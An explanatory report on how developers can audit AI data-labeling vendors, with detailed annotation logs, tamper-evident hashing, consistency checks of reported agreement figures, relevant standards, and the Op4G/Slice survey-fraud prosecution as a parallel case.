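An annotator code is stable if it stays with one person for the whole project. If the software issues new codes with each batch, the client can't follow anyone's work over time. The client can use submission times to tell first-pass labels from later changes, but only if the software records each change as a new entry and keeps the old one.

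A reliability score means little without its formula. Suppose an annotator gets 90% on hidden test questions and 98% from a reviewer who barely reads the work. The annotator scores 94% if the vendor averages the two results, and about 96% if it gives the reviewer's decisions four times as much weight. A client who has both results can ignore the reviewer's and use the 90%.

Delivered files often lack some of these fields. *输出清单中的标签验证和调整数据*, a documentation page for Amazon Web Services' labeling service, shows a sample record of a check on a box someone drew around a bird. The record has the verdict ("bad"), a confidence value, the job's name, one timestamp and the reviewer's comment that the box is too wide. It has no code for the reviewer and no opening time. A client with only this record couldn't tell how long the check took, or whether the person who drew the box also checked it. Other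 files from the same job may hold those details, so the client should ask for every file.

### Records that clients may forget to request

The client can check the delivery against its own list of the comparisons it sent, but it doesn't know which 1,000 the vendor chose for double labeling. The vendor could leave out 200 of those without the client noticing, unless it had to hand over the list before work began or the client chose the 1,000 itself. Either way, annotators should not know which comparisons are on the list, because they might take more care with those.

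The developer also needs records of assignments that annotators didn't complete. Suppose a vendor assigns 1,250 comparisons to two people each, and on 250 of them one person skips the task because it is hard. The two labels match on 730 of the other 1,000, so the vendor reports 73% agreement. If the pairs would have agreed on only half of the skipped comparisons, agreement on all 1,250 would have been 68%. The developer could not detect this gap from a log of completed work, even one that included every label.

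Vendors should keep the labels of annotators they remove, even when the removal was justified. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) describes a tweet dataset whose makers tested crowdworkers on examples that three linguists had labeled identically, then deleted all the work of anyone who scored below 70%. The rule is sensible, but a client can't check that a vendor applied such a rule evenly without the test results and labels of the people who failed.

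Guidelines change during a project, so each label needs the version number the annotator was using. Otherwise, two annotators who correctly followed different versions may appear careless. The developer should also collect the vendor's own training materials and its answers to annotators' questions. If a manager tells annotators to prefer answers that comply with dangerous requests, the instruction is more likely to be in a chat message or a training video than in the official guidelines.

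The last record is the key that links each account to a person whose identity the vendor has verified. Without it, the client can't tell whether 40 accounts belong to 40 people or to five. The client doesn't need names for this, so the vendor can issue one code per person instead of one per account and keep the names in a separate file that only a few people can open. Someone outside the vendor should still check a sample of codes against identity documents, since a dishonest vendor could issue two codes to one person.

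### One comparison from assignment to adjudication

This invented log tracks comparison 417 from the running example. Every entry is from the same day, and all the annotators used version 3 of the guidelines.

| Time | Person | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | Annotator 12 | Assigned | |
| 09:02:14 | Annotator 12 | Opened | |
| 09:04:51 | Annotator 12 | Submitted | A |
| 09:10:03 | Annotator 31 | Assigned | |
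| 09:40:03 | Annotator 31 | Expired | No label |
| 11:15:12 | Annotator 27 | Assigned | |
| 11:15:20 | Annotator 27 | Opened | |
| 11:17:02 | Annotator 27 | Submitted | B |
| 14:30:00 | Adjudicator 4 | Opened | Both labels visible |
| 14:33:40 | Adjudicator 4 | Decided | B, because answer A contains a factual error |

If the vendor delivers only "417: B", the client can't tell that the annotators disagreed. Comparison 417 is one of the 270 disagreements in the true records, but its final label would be the same if both annotators had initially chosen B. The client also can't see which annotator the adjudicator overruled, how long each person spent, or that annotator 31 let the assignment expire. It can't reconstruct any of this from the 10,000 final labels, which are compatible with almost any rate of first-pass agreement.

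The log should also record the method that produced the final label. Kunilovskaya and colleagues distinguish between majority votes, votes weighted by reliability, expert rulings, tiebreaks by a third annotator, and discussion. All of these can produce the same label, but a third annotator adds a new judgment, whereas a majority vote only counts existing ones.

A file of majority labels doesn't show how much the annotators disagreed. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used experienced annotators from a professional labeling company. On one task, only two or three annotators chose the majority label for 53.3% of the items, while on another, four or five chose it for 89.9%.

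*Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015) found a larger loss in a biomedical dataset. Individual annotators had agreed with the final labels only 42.5% of the time, or 74.7% after the researchers set aside disagreements about which terms to mark. The paper recommends publishing the level of agreement for every label, so that people training or testing a system can tell which labels are doubtful.

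### Who keeps the log

The client can get these records in three ways, which differ in how much the vendor can change before the client has a copy.

| Arrangement | When the client has the records | What the vendor can change unnoticed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export from the vendor's platform | After the vendor finishes the batch | Any entry, until the export | The client relies on software it doesn't control |
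| Continuous copying to the client | Within minutes of each event | Entries it has not yet copied | Both companies must maintain the connection |
| Labeling on the client's platform | Immediately | Nothing in the log, if the vendor has no administrator access | The client must run the software and can watch workers closely |

An export at the end is cheapest, and it may be enough for a client whose main worry is carelessness. It gives little protection against a dishonest manager, who can wait until all the labels are in, see that agreement is 73%, and choose which disagreements to delete.

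Continuous copying removes that advantage, because the client already has the 270 disagreements when the manager learns the total. A vendor could still hold back first labels until the second ones arrive, then adjust them before copying. To catch this, the client can compare the time on each entry with when the copy arrived, and ask about long delays.

When annotators work on the client's platform, the vendor cannot edit the log, but the annotators can still share answers in a group chat or paste every comparison into an AI model. They could also do the work in the vendor's software first and enter only the agreed answers on the client's platform. The log would then accurately record answers that were not first-pass labels. In a payment dispute, the vendor may also suspect the client of editing the log, so both companies should keep a copy.

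### What tamper-evident logs prove

A client that can't copy the log continuously can still make later changes detectable. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short code called a hash. Changing one character of the record produces a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a second record with the same hash. In a hash-chained log, each new hash also covers the previous one:

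h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

Here r_i is entry i in the log, h_i is its hash and H is the hash function. If someone changes entry 500, its hash and every hash after it change.

The hash chain protects the client only if the client holds at least one hash that the vendor can't replace. The running example would produce about 37,500 entries if the software logged every assignment, opening and decision. A vendor that kept the whole chain to itself could edit 182 labels and recalculate all the hashes in about a second. If the vendor had to email the latest hash to the client every evening, it could rewrite without detection only the entries made since the last email.

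Digital signatures add evidence of who approved an entry. A valid signature shows that someone with access to a particular secret key signed that exact text. If each annotator controls their own key, a manager can't later attach a different label to an annotator's signature. But if the labeling software holds everyone's keys, a signature shows only that the entry went through the software.

Recorded times can also be falsified, because the vendor can set its own clock. An independent timestamping service can sign a hash of an entry together with the current time. This proves that the entry existed by then, but it doesn't show when the work took place, because the entry could be older.

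These tools detect changes made after the software recorded an entry. They don't show that the entry was true or reveal events the software never logged. If a script fills in the second annotator's labels during working hours, the false labels will have valid hashes, signatures and timestamps. To find out whether labels reflect careful human judgment, the client needs labels from people outside the vendor.

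### Expert comparisons in MENLO

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Meta, describes a systematic comparison of a vendor's labels with those of outside experts. The researchers built their own annotation tool and collected ratings from 1 to 5 for 6,423 pairs of AI answers in 47 language varieties. The vendor supplied annotators for all 47 and verified their identity and location. For 43 of the varieties, the researchers also hired one expert per variety to label a subset of the items.

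The researchers list "vendor-specific QA reports" as part of the quality system they developed. This suggests that the client monitored the vendor's quality itself, unlike the client in the running example, which relied on the vendor's own report.

The researchers trained the experts separately, so the experts could catch misunderstandings that a language's annotators shared. The dataset's average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 doesn't rule out such misunderstandings. However, four languages had no expert, and the others had only one each, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the vendor was wrong. The paper's description of the quality process also omits how often vendor and expert labels matched.

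Even this careful paper gives annotator counts that readers can't reconcile without a list of annotator codes. It states that the vendor provided three annotators per language, or 141 people, but it lists between 429 and 530 annotators for each of the four qualities rated. Both could be true if three people worked on each item and the vendor rotated them. An honest vendor's report can contain the same ambiguity.

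The results also show why a client needs records for each language. The researchers improved their guidelines after a pilot in which annotators rated how well answers fit local culture. The share of rating pairs no more than one point apart then rose from 75% to 84% on average across five languages, but fell from 79% to 71% in Italian. Expert labels could show whether the Italian ratings were wrong, but the client would need the log to find out whether the problem came from one annotator, one week or one version of the guidelines.

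### What standards and guidance require

China's market regulator, SAMR, has a standard that lists labeling records in detail. *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), known as GB/T 45674, took effect on November 1, 2025, and is recommended rather than compulsory. To comply, a labeling organization must record who made and who corrected each corrected label, both versions of the label, and the time of each. For every check, it must record the reviewer, the time, the result, any problems, and how it handled them. It must also keep records of assignments and adjudications.

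An assessor then inspects these records. The assessor also performs some typical actions in the labeling software and checks whether the log records them correctly. This test takes little effort, and any client could do it too. It shows that the software can keep an accurate log, but it doesn't rule out edits to old entries.

The standard would not have fully protected the client in the running example. It doesn't require the vendor to give the client the records, keep them for a set period, or make changes to them detectable. It also requires only one timestamp per review, so the client couldn't directly measure how long a reviewer had a comparison open. The client could still check the time between a reviewer's consecutive approvals, and a run of approvals a few seconds apart would be suspicious.

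The standard's rule for discarding batches also gives vendors a reason to falsify their reports. The standard recommends that safety labels make up at least 3% of a dataset, which would be 300 of the 10,000 items. If more than 5% of the safety labels fail review, the organization must discard the batch. A vendor with 15 failures among the 300 could deliver the batch, but with 16 it would lose all the work.

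CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the 2024 draft into English as *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2025). The draft barred anyone from holding more than one role in the same task. The final text stops people from reviewing a task they labeled, but doesn't explicitly stop an annotator from adjudicating a dispute over their own label. CSET also points out that "safety" in the draft includes political censorship. The record-keeping rules therefore serve purposes besides checking vendors' figures.

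An older and more general Chinese standard, GB/T 42755, *Code of practice for data labeling of machine learning* (2023), covers the whole labeling process and places the internal quality inspection before delivery. According to the standard, the written description of a task usually includes the method and measures the client will use to accept the work. A client could use that description to list the records it needs.

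The international counterpart is the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning. Its parts cover measures and reporting, management and governance, according to ISO (2025). Part 4, published by ISO (2024), has clauses on assigning labeling tasks, controlling the process, checking results and revising them. The last three topics share a single page, which leaves little room to specify the fields in a log. In *ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification*, SGS offers vendors a certificate for Part 3, on managing data quality, and describes the requirements as generic. A certificate would therefore be evidence that a vendor is organized, but it wouldn't show that a reported figure of 91% is true.

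Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024), a draft from a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, is mainly about workers' conditions. It advises clients to review quality trends monthly or quarterly, but doesn't tell them to request individual labels or review logs. It does include a question that would help with verification, about how many workers left in the past year, with those who quit counted separately from those the vendor dismissed for poor performance or misconduct. A client could compare the answer with the removed annotators in the log. In its *Public Comment* form, Partnership on AI explains that it did not specify what evidence to provide because vendors' situations vary so much.

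None of this guidance gives the client in the running example a clear right to the log, so the contract has to. Useful terms would include:

- The raw records are part of the delivery, and the vendor gets paid only when they are complete.
- "Agreement" means agreement between first-pass labels on every double-labeled item.
- The vendor sends log entries, or at least the latest hash, by a fixed time each day.
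- Subcontractors keep the same records and give the client the same access.
- The vendor keeps the records for a stated period after delivery.
- The client or its auditor may inspect the records and interview reviewers.

Paying for complete records has an advantage over paying for a minimum agreement score, because a vendor that honestly reports 73% loses nothing.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

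Vendors and workers have good reasons to object to detailed logs. Opening and closing times show when someone took a break, worked slowly or logged in at night, and a manager could use them to demand faster work. Partnership on AI advises clients to ask whether a vendor tracks keystrokes or uses other surveillance, and whether workers know about it. A client that requests logs should have to answer the same questions.

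To check the vendor's figures, the client needs the times at which a person opened and submitted each item, but not keystrokes, screenshots or webcam images. The contract can forbid the client and the vendor from using these times to set pay or speed targets. Workers may reasonably doubt that a vendor under pressure would obey that rule, so it is safer to limit who at the vendor can see individual times.

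Some researchers avoid the privacy problem by keeping less personal data. *ReportLogic* (2026) employed 25 annotators to judge AI-written reports, collected no personally identifiable information and analyzed their answers only in aggregate. A client could not recalculate a vendor's statistics from totals alone, though a vendor might cite this practice as a reason to deliver nothing more. Records that identify annotators by code would let the client recalculate the statistics without names.

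Codes only partly protect annotators' identities. In a project like MENLO, with one expert per language, the code for the Danish expert identifies that person to anyone who knows the team. Working hours can also identify someone. The client can reduce the risk by limiting access to the log and by replacing clock times with durations after it finishes its checks.

How long to keep records is harder to settle. Deleting logs soon after delivery protects workers, but problems may surface much later, when the developer has no logs to check. iMerit gives the example of a client whose vendor had no logs for 18-month-old datasets. One compromise is to keep the coded records for as long as the developer trains on the data, but delete the key linking codes to names once an auditor has confirmed that each code belongs to a different person.

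Deletion can also conflict with a hash chain, since removing an entry normally makes the chain impossible to check. The software can avoid this by storing each entry separately and putting only its hash in the chain. It should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could work out a deleted label by hashing "annotator 12 chose A" and "annotator 12 chose B" and seeing which result matches. Once the software deletes the entry and its random number, no one can work out the label from the remaining hash.

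The trade-secret objection is about bargaining power as well as methods. A log that shows an average of two minutes per comparison helps the client estimate the vendor's labor costs and press for a lower price. It may also reveal how the vendor selects and trains its best people. An outside auditor can examine the full log and give the client only the recalculated figures, with their counts. If the vendor sends the client a hash of the log every day, the auditor can later confirm that the log hasn't been changed since, without showing the client its contents.

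An auditor helps only if the vendor can't control the result. The client should choose the auditor, give it the original list of items, and require it to report how many items, people and reviews each figure includes. A letter stating that the auditor "verified" the 91% would leave the client with the same doubts as the original report.

Storage is a small part of the cost. At 300 bytes per entry, the 37,500 entries in the running example take up about 11 megabytes. Adapting the software, protecting the data and paying someone to examine it cost more. A client with little money could ask for full logs of only the 1,000 double-labeled comparisons and the 2,000 reviews, which are enough to recalculate all four figures in the vendor's report. The client would then be less likely to trace a problem in the comparisons that only one person labeled and nobody reviewed.

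## Recalculating the vendor's figures and testing for discrepancies

A client can test some quality reports before it has any raw records. Suppose a vendor double-labels 200 comparisons and reports 91.3% agreement. That figure is impossible because 182 matches would give 91.0% and 183 would give 91.5%.

Psychologists use a check called GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) to test whether a reported average is possible for the given sample size. It works for any average of whole numbers, including percent agreement, in which each item counts as 1 or 0. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of ways to spot anomalies in psychology data, gives the example of 25 people rating their mood from 1 to 7. Their average can be 6.96 or 7.00, but not 6.98.

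*The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) examined 260 psychology articles and could apply its check to only 71. Of those, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible average.

The check works only if the report gives enough decimal places for the number of items, and the vendor in the running example gave none. With 200 items, only two of the ten figures from 91.0% to 91.9% are possible, so someone who picked one of the ten at random would have an 80% chance of picking an impossible one. With 1,000 items, all ten are possible.

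The vendor divided 730 matches by 800 comparisons instead of all 1,000, which gives 91.25%. Reporting the figure to two decimals would have exposed the omission, because each comparison out of 1,000 is worth exactly 0.1 percentage points, so no number of matches could produce 91.25%.

A figure reported to one decimal place would have been less useful. Some software rounds 91.25 up to 91.3, and some rounds it to the nearest even digit, giving 91.2. *Statistical heartburn*, which applied the GRIM test to four articles from a Cornell University laboratory, accepted either result in such cases, and a client should do the same.

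### Testing several figures together

When several figures are calculated from the same counts, only some combinations of them are possible. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes a general test based on this for programs that sort items into two classes. Given the number of items in each class, the test checks whether any single table of right and wrong answers could have produced all the published scores.

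The simplest method is to try every possible table. If none fits the reported scores, either the scores or the description of the test must be wrong. The method doesn't rely on probabilities, so it produces no false alarms as long as the user allows for rounding and describes the test correctly.

A faster version uses ranges. In *mlscorecheck*, Kovács and Fazekas (2023) use an example with 100 positive and 1,000 negative items. The program correctly identified 81% of the positives, or 81 items. Its overall accuracy was 0.8464, so allowing for rounding, it got between 930.93 and 931.15 items right. The only whole number in that range is 931, which leaves 850 correct negatives. If someone misreported the accuracy as 0.8474, the range would be 932.03 to 932.25, which contains no whole number.

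Their free software has ten test functions for two-class problems, six for problems with more classes and one for numerical predictions. For a single two-class table, it covers 20 scores, including Cohen's kappa but not Krippendorff's alpha. It can also test averages over several groups of items, but only for four simple scores, including accuracy. A vendor's average of weekly agreement percentages has the same form as an average of accuracies, so a client that knows the number of items in each week could test it the same way.

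The method can also show which items someone counted. Fazekas and Kovács describe their earlier study of 100 papers on finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The useful part of each photograph is a circle, and the pixels outside it, about 30% of the total, are easy to classify. Some researchers had counted those pixels and others had not, usually without saying so. About 30% of the scores matched neither way of counting, and the rest matched only one of the two.

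### Adding kappa and the label totals

A client can apply the test to two annotators by treating the first annotator's labels as the right answers and agreement as accuracy. The software then needs only the first annotator's totals, which are 540 As and 460 Bs in the running example.

If the report also gives the second annotator's totals, the client can do the test by hand. The second annotator chose A 530 times. Because both annotators' totals are fixed, each additional comparison on which both chose A requires another on which both chose B, so the number of matches can only change in steps of two. The annotators could have matched on 910 or 912 comparisons but not on 911, so a reported agreement rate of 91.1% would be false.

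The totals also determine kappa. At 91% agreement, allowing for rounding, it must lie between 0.81 and 0.83, so if a vendor reported 0.75, at least one of its figures would be wrong. Without the totals, the client can test only the upper limit. With two possible labels and 91% agreement, kappa cannot exceed 0.83, but it could be far lower if one label dominated.

Some contradictions can be spotted without software. Fazekas and Kovács found a paper whose reported accuracy was higher than its success rates on both positive and negative items, which is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of the two. Likewise, overall agreement can't be higher than agreement in the best batch.

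The figures in the running example pass all these tests. Hundreds of different tables fit 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.82, because the vendor rounded both figures and gave no totals.

Reuel and colleagues give readers much more to check in their study of AI social-impact evaluations. Two annotators scored 390 items from 0 to 3. Of these items, 140 came from reports published with a model's release (20 models in seven categories) and 250 from later reports. The annotators' scores matched exactly on 333 items, which is 85.4%, as the study states. A figure of 85.3% would have been wrong, because 332 matches give 85.1% and 333 give 85.4%.

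The study's other counts are also consistent. The two scores were within one point of each other on 375 items and further apart on 15, which adds up to 390. Subtracting the 333 exact matches from the 375 leaves 42 one-point gaps. Two of the 15 larger gaps were three points, so the other 13 were two points. These counts give the whole distribution of gaps, but they aren't enough to recalculate the study's two alphas, which also depend on how often annotators used each score and on which of the two groups each gap came from.

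### Reconciling the counts

The client can calculate the figures itself from the raw records. It should first check that the records are complete by matching the comparisons it sent with those the vendor assigned, returned, dropped and billed. Each comparison should have one outcome, such as delivered, rejected or canceled. The client should match comparisons by identifier, since 50 missing comparisons and 50 duplicates would leave the total unchanged.

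Suppose the vendor deleted one label from each of the 200 disagreements it left out, so that they looked like ordinary single-labeled comparisons. The delivery would still contain 10,000 final labels, but the log would not match the other records:

| Record | Comparisons with one label | Comparisons with two labels | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment list | 9,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Invoice | 9,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
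| Log | 9,200 | 800 | 10,800 |

The invoice is useful because the people who prepare it want the vendor to be paid for all its work. The vendor would have to give up payment for 200 labels to make the invoice match the log. This check fails if the contract sets one price per delivered comparison, regardless of how many people labeled it.

The client then rebuilds the list of double-labeled comparisons from the assignments, because the surviving labels would lead it back to the vendor's 800.

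### Recalculating agreement and review rates

For each comparison on the rebuilt list, the client takes the first label each person submitted and ignores later changes. It should write its own program for this, because running the vendor's could repeat the vendor's mistake. It should then check the program against about 20 comparisons that someone has counted by hand.

If the client's recalculated figure differs from the one in the report, the client should try to reproduce the vendor's figure. Suppose the vendor reported 91% agreement, but the client counts 730 agreements in 1,000 comparisons, or 73%. Dividing 730 by 800 gives about 91%, so the client can focus on why 200 comparisons are missing from the vendor's total.

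Next, the client divides the results by batch, by type of comparison and by annotator. With 40 annotators, a typical pair shares only one or two of the 1,000 comparisons, so a pair is worth examining separately only if it shares many more. Each annotator has about 50 double-labeled comparisons, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. About two of the 40 annotators will fall outside that margin by chance, so one low score is a reason to read that person's work before drawing any conclusion.

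The client should also recalculate the review figures. It matches each review to a delivered comparison, counts each comparison only once even if two people reviewed it, and separates out approvals that took under five seconds. It should also check the 40 rejected labels against the final file. If any remain unchanged, reviewers found errors that nobody corrected. If the file contains changed labels with no review or adjudication to explain them, someone altered the data outside the recorded process.

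### Three causes of the same figure

Leaving out disagreements, changing labels after discussion and copying labels all produced 91% in the running example. With a complete log, the client would find different traces of each:

| | 200 disagreements left out | 182 disagreements settled by discussion | 675 second labels copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons assigned to two people | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
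| Comparisons in the vendor's calculation | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labels changed after submission | 0 | 182 | 0 |
| Agreement between first-pass labels | 73% | 73% | 91.2% |

A reviewer can detect the omission from the counts and, if the software kept the original labels, the discussion from the edits. All 182 edits turned a disagreement into a match. If annotators had only been correcting their own mistakes, without knowing their colleagues' labels, some edits would have turned matches into disagreements.

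Copying a colleague's labels leaves no gap in the counts and no edits, so the client has to look for patterns in the agreement rates. Suppose each of the 40 annotators labeled 25 comparisons that a colleague had already labeled. If 27 of them copied every label, making 675 copies in total, those 27 would agree perfectly with their colleagues, and the other 13 would agree about 73% of the time. An honest annotator who normally agrees 73% of the time would match on all 25 comparisons only about once in 2,600 tries.

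If every annotator copied about two thirds of the time, none would stand out. The client could then compare submission times, because an annotator can't copy a label that doesn't exist yet. If both annotators were working at the same time on 150 of the 1,000 comparisons, so that neither could see the other's answer, agreement would be about 73% on those and 94% on the other 850. This test would miss annotators who shared their answers in a chat before submitting them, or who asked the same AI model.

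### How much the figures vary by chance

If the client and the vendor calculate a figure from the same 1,000 comparisons in the same way, they should get the same result, and a margin of error can't excuse a difference. The client needs a margin of error when it uses those comparisons to draw conclusions about others, such as the 9,000 that only one person labeled, or when it compares one week with another.

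A common way to estimate the margin of error is the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples from the same source. A program picks 1,000 comparisons at random from the 1,000 in the log, putting each one back before picking the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates agreement and kappa for this new set, then repeats the process at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each statistic form its 95% confidence interval.

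In the true records, agreement is 73% (interval about 70% to 76%) and kappa is 0.46 (interval about 0.40 to 0.51). Honest annotators working in the same way would practically never reach 91% agreement on a random sample of similar comparisons.

The program should pick whole comparisons, with both labels. Hughes recommends this for Krippendorff's alpha after testing it in simulations. He found that another method, which Krippendorff recommended and two software packages use, produced intervals that were much too narrow. Its supposed 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 74% of the time. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) also found that the customary method performed very poorly in small samples.

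*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) instead picks single labels when measuring how consistently a language model labels text. With only two labels per comparison, picking labels singly would break up many pairs, and a carelessly written program could match a label with a copy of itself.

Picking whole comparisons still treats each one as independent, although the same 40 people made all the judgments. If some annotators are much more careful than others, agreement depends partly on who worked on the batch. Suppose they worked in 20 fixed pairs, each pair labeled 50 comparisons, and the pairs' true agreement rates had a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The margin of error for a new batch by similar annotators would then be about five points either way instead of three. To account for this, the program should pick whole pairs of annotators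 at random, along with everything they labeled.

This is harder when annotators work with many different partners, because each comparison belongs to two people. The client can instead leave out one annotator at a time and see how much the result changes. Hughes's software can do this for alpha, and it can also leave out single items. In one of his examples, with 12 items and four annotators, alpha was 0.74 with an interval from 0.46 to 1.00. Leaving out one item, which all four annotators had labeled differently, raised alpha to 0.86.

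A bootstrap interval accounts only for chance variation. If annotators copied 675 labels, the interval would be about 89% to 93%, which looks precise but does not contain the 73% the client wants to know.

### Innocent causes of a mismatch

Inconsistent figures are common even where nobody suspects fraud. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a check of roughly 250,000 statistical results in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. *Tools of the data detective* attributes impossible averages mostly to carelessness and only rarely to dishonesty.

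Rounding causes the smallest gaps, up to half a percentage point if the vendor reports whole numbers. The gap can be larger when someone calculates one figure from another that is already rounded.

Missing labels can cause larger discrepancies. Suppose the second label is missing for 40 of the 1,000 comparisons, and the annotators matched on 701 of the other 960. Software that ignores incomplete comparisons, as Hughes's does, gives 73.0% agreement, while software that treats a blank as a disagreement gives 70.1%. The reason for the blank can matter too. *Measuring agreement among several raters*, which extends Fleiss' kappa, distinguishes labels lost by accident from those that the design never called for. Its formula uses the number of people who had the chance to judge each item, and a client can't work out that number from the labels alone.

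Even if both sides have complete data, different software settings can produce different figures. One program may treat ratings from 1 to 5 as an ordered scale while another treats them as unrelated categories. One may average the kappas from several batches while another pools the counts before calculating kappa. In an example with five groups of similar size, Fazekas and Kovács got 0.6165 by averaging and 0.6147 by pooling. The difference is harmless but could puzzle someone expecting identical figures.

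A vendor can have a good reason to exclude comparisons in which the two annotators used different versions of the guidelines. But that rule would exclude matches too. If the change in guidelines had no effect on agreement, about 146 of every 200 excluded comparisons would be matches. The rule therefore can't explain why the vendor in the running example excluded only disagreements.

Sometimes figures disagree because the vendor and the person checking them use the same term for different things. Fazekas and Kovács tested seven influential papers on classifying images of skin lesions and found inconsistent scores in five. In three of the five, only a handful of scores were inconsistent, possibly because of typing errors. The fourth paper used an unusual weighting that made one standard score identical to another, and its scores were consistent once this was taken into account. Fazekas and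 Kovács did not resolve the inconsistency in the fifth.

### An order of inquiry before alleging fraud

Anyone who accuses a vendor too early may be blaming it for their own programming error. But asking questions also warns a dishonest manager, so the client needs to protect the evidence first. A sensible order is:

1. Save a copy of the report, the log, the invoice and the delivered file, with their dates and hashes. If possible, delay training on the batch.
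2. Have a second person repeat the client's calculation.
3. Check that both sides used the same version of the log. The vendor may have written its report before the last labels arrived.
4. Ask the vendor for its definition of agreement, its program and the identifiers of every comparison it counted. Asking for these as routine information doesn't accuse anyone.
5. Test each explanation against the records. If the vendor says it excluded unfinished comparisons, the log should show that all 200 were unfinished on the date of the report.
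6. Recalculate the figures for earlier deliveries, to see whether the errors always favor the vendor.
7. Ask who removed the comparisons, when, and on whose instructions. Someone outside that manager's team should do the interviews.

At the fifth step, the client in the running example might find that the vendor made an honest error and its program skipped comparisons awaiting adjudication. That would explain why every excluded comparison was a disagreement, since matches don't need adjudication.

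A client can establish from the records that the vendor left out 200 disagreements long before anyone knows why. The client can then reject the figure, demand a correction and withhold any bonus that depended on it without alleging fraud. To show that someone intended to deceive, the client will usually need messages, testimony or a record of that person seeing the 73% before reporting 91%.

If the recalculated figures match the report, the client knows that the report fits the records, but not yet that the records are true. *Beyond fabrication* similarly distinguishes checking whether numbers are consistent with one another from checking them against outside evidence. A manager who invents 1,000 second labels can make 912 of them match the first labels, give them believable times and issue a matching invoice. The counts would reconcile and agreement would come to 91.2%, even though nobody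 had labeled the items a second time.

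## When the raw records are fabricated

In the running example, a manager could invent the second labels with a short script that repeats the first annotator's choice on 912 of the 1,000 double-labeled comparisons, reverses it on the other 88, and fills in annotator codes and times.

Asking a vendor for more detail doesn't expose fabricated records, because whoever invents them can start with the reported figures and work backwards. If the client also wants label totals, weekly results or figures to two decimal places, the vendor has a few more numbers to match. Checking the arithmetic may reveal contradictions in careless work, but a careful fabrication can pass every test.

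How much harm this does to the training data depends on what the vendor invented:

| What the vendor invented | Effect on the 10,000 delivered labels |
|---|---|
| The 1,000 second labels | The labels are real and right about 84% of the time, but about 270 disagreements never came to light |
| The 2,000 reviews | The labels are real, but nobody corrected the errors that reviewers would have found |
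| Half of the first labels, chosen at random | The labels are right about 67% of the time |

### The Op4G and Slice case

The closest proven parallel comes from market research, not AI labeling. Op4G, short for "Opinions for Good", was a New Hampshire company that kept a panel of people willing to take surveys. Clients hired it to find specific participants, such as patients with a certain disease. Participants split a small payment with a charity of their choice.

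Ryan Stoudt was a vice president of sales at Op4G and later chief revenue officer of another company, Slice. In his *Plea Agreement* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, he accepted a statement of facts saying that several people at Op4G agreed in about 2014 to fabricate survey data to increase revenue, and that he joined them shortly afterwards. They recruited employees, relatives and friends to take the same surveys repeatedly while posing as genuine participants. They called the recruits "ants", gave each an ID number, and paid them for every false survey. The ants worked in the United States, Serbia, India, Brazil and elsewhere. In March 2020, for example, Stoudt emailed instructions for a survey of adults with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis who were taking biologic drugs.

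These clients received individual survey responses, not just a summary, and some of them checked for fraud. They threw out surveys completed too quickly or submitted repeatedly from one internet address, and often used screening questions to exclude people outside the target group. The conspirators coached the ants to give acceptable answers and keep the metadata looking normal, and sometimes mixed the false responses with real ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs".

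Around 2018, some of the conspirators began moving the operation to Slice. Between 2014 and the beginning of 2025, the two companies billed clients over $10 million for work that included false data. Such work helped generate about 90% of their revenue over the last six years. A survey with a few invented responses among many real ones would still count toward that figure, so the share of responses that were false may be lower.

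Kristen Tripphahn, who exposed the scheme, joined Op4G as chief operating officer in February 2022. She later wrote that she discovered the truth about the company after six months, according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers*. Op4G closed in about 2022, but the tainted billing continued for more than two years after her discovery.

### Guilty pleas and remaining allegations

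In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire announced charges against eight people in *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*. Four have since pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The first three dates below come from the office's *Third Man Pleads Guilty for Role in $10 Million International Fraudulent Market*, and the last comes from local news coverage.

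| Defendant | Guilty plea | Scheduled sentencing |
|---|---|---|
| Frank Hayden | February 2, 2026 | May 12, 2026 |
| Daniel Harriman | February 24, 2026 | June 15, 2026 |
| Ryan Stoudt | March 5, 2026 | June 25, 2026 |
| Frank Nappo | Reported in August 2026 | Not reported |

No sentence for any of the four appears to be public as of early October 2026, although three of the scheduled sentencing dates have passed. The maximum is 20 years in prison. Stoudt and the prosecutors agreed to treat the loss as between $9.5 million and $25 million for sentencing purposes. He also accepted shared liability for at least $9.5 million in restitution. The prosecutors promised to recommend a sentence at the bottom of the guideline range, but the judge does not have to follow these terms.

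The other four defendants have no publicly reported guilty pleas and are presumed innocent. Stoudt's agreement describes three of them as conspirators, but his admissions don't establish their guilt.

Investigators allege that the scheme had at least 64 victims, including Google, Seattle Children's Hospital and several universities, according to WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme*. The case concerns survey data, and the public documents don't suggest that anyone used the false responses to train an AI system.

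### What happened to the clients

David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, hired Op4G in 2020 for a federally funded study of mindfulness. He was about to publish the main paper when he learned of the indictment. An FBI agent told him that not all of Op4G's data were fake, but that there was no way to know how badly his own were tainted. Victorson's team threw out the whole dataset, collected new data and repeated the analysis. The numbers changed slightly, but the main findings held.

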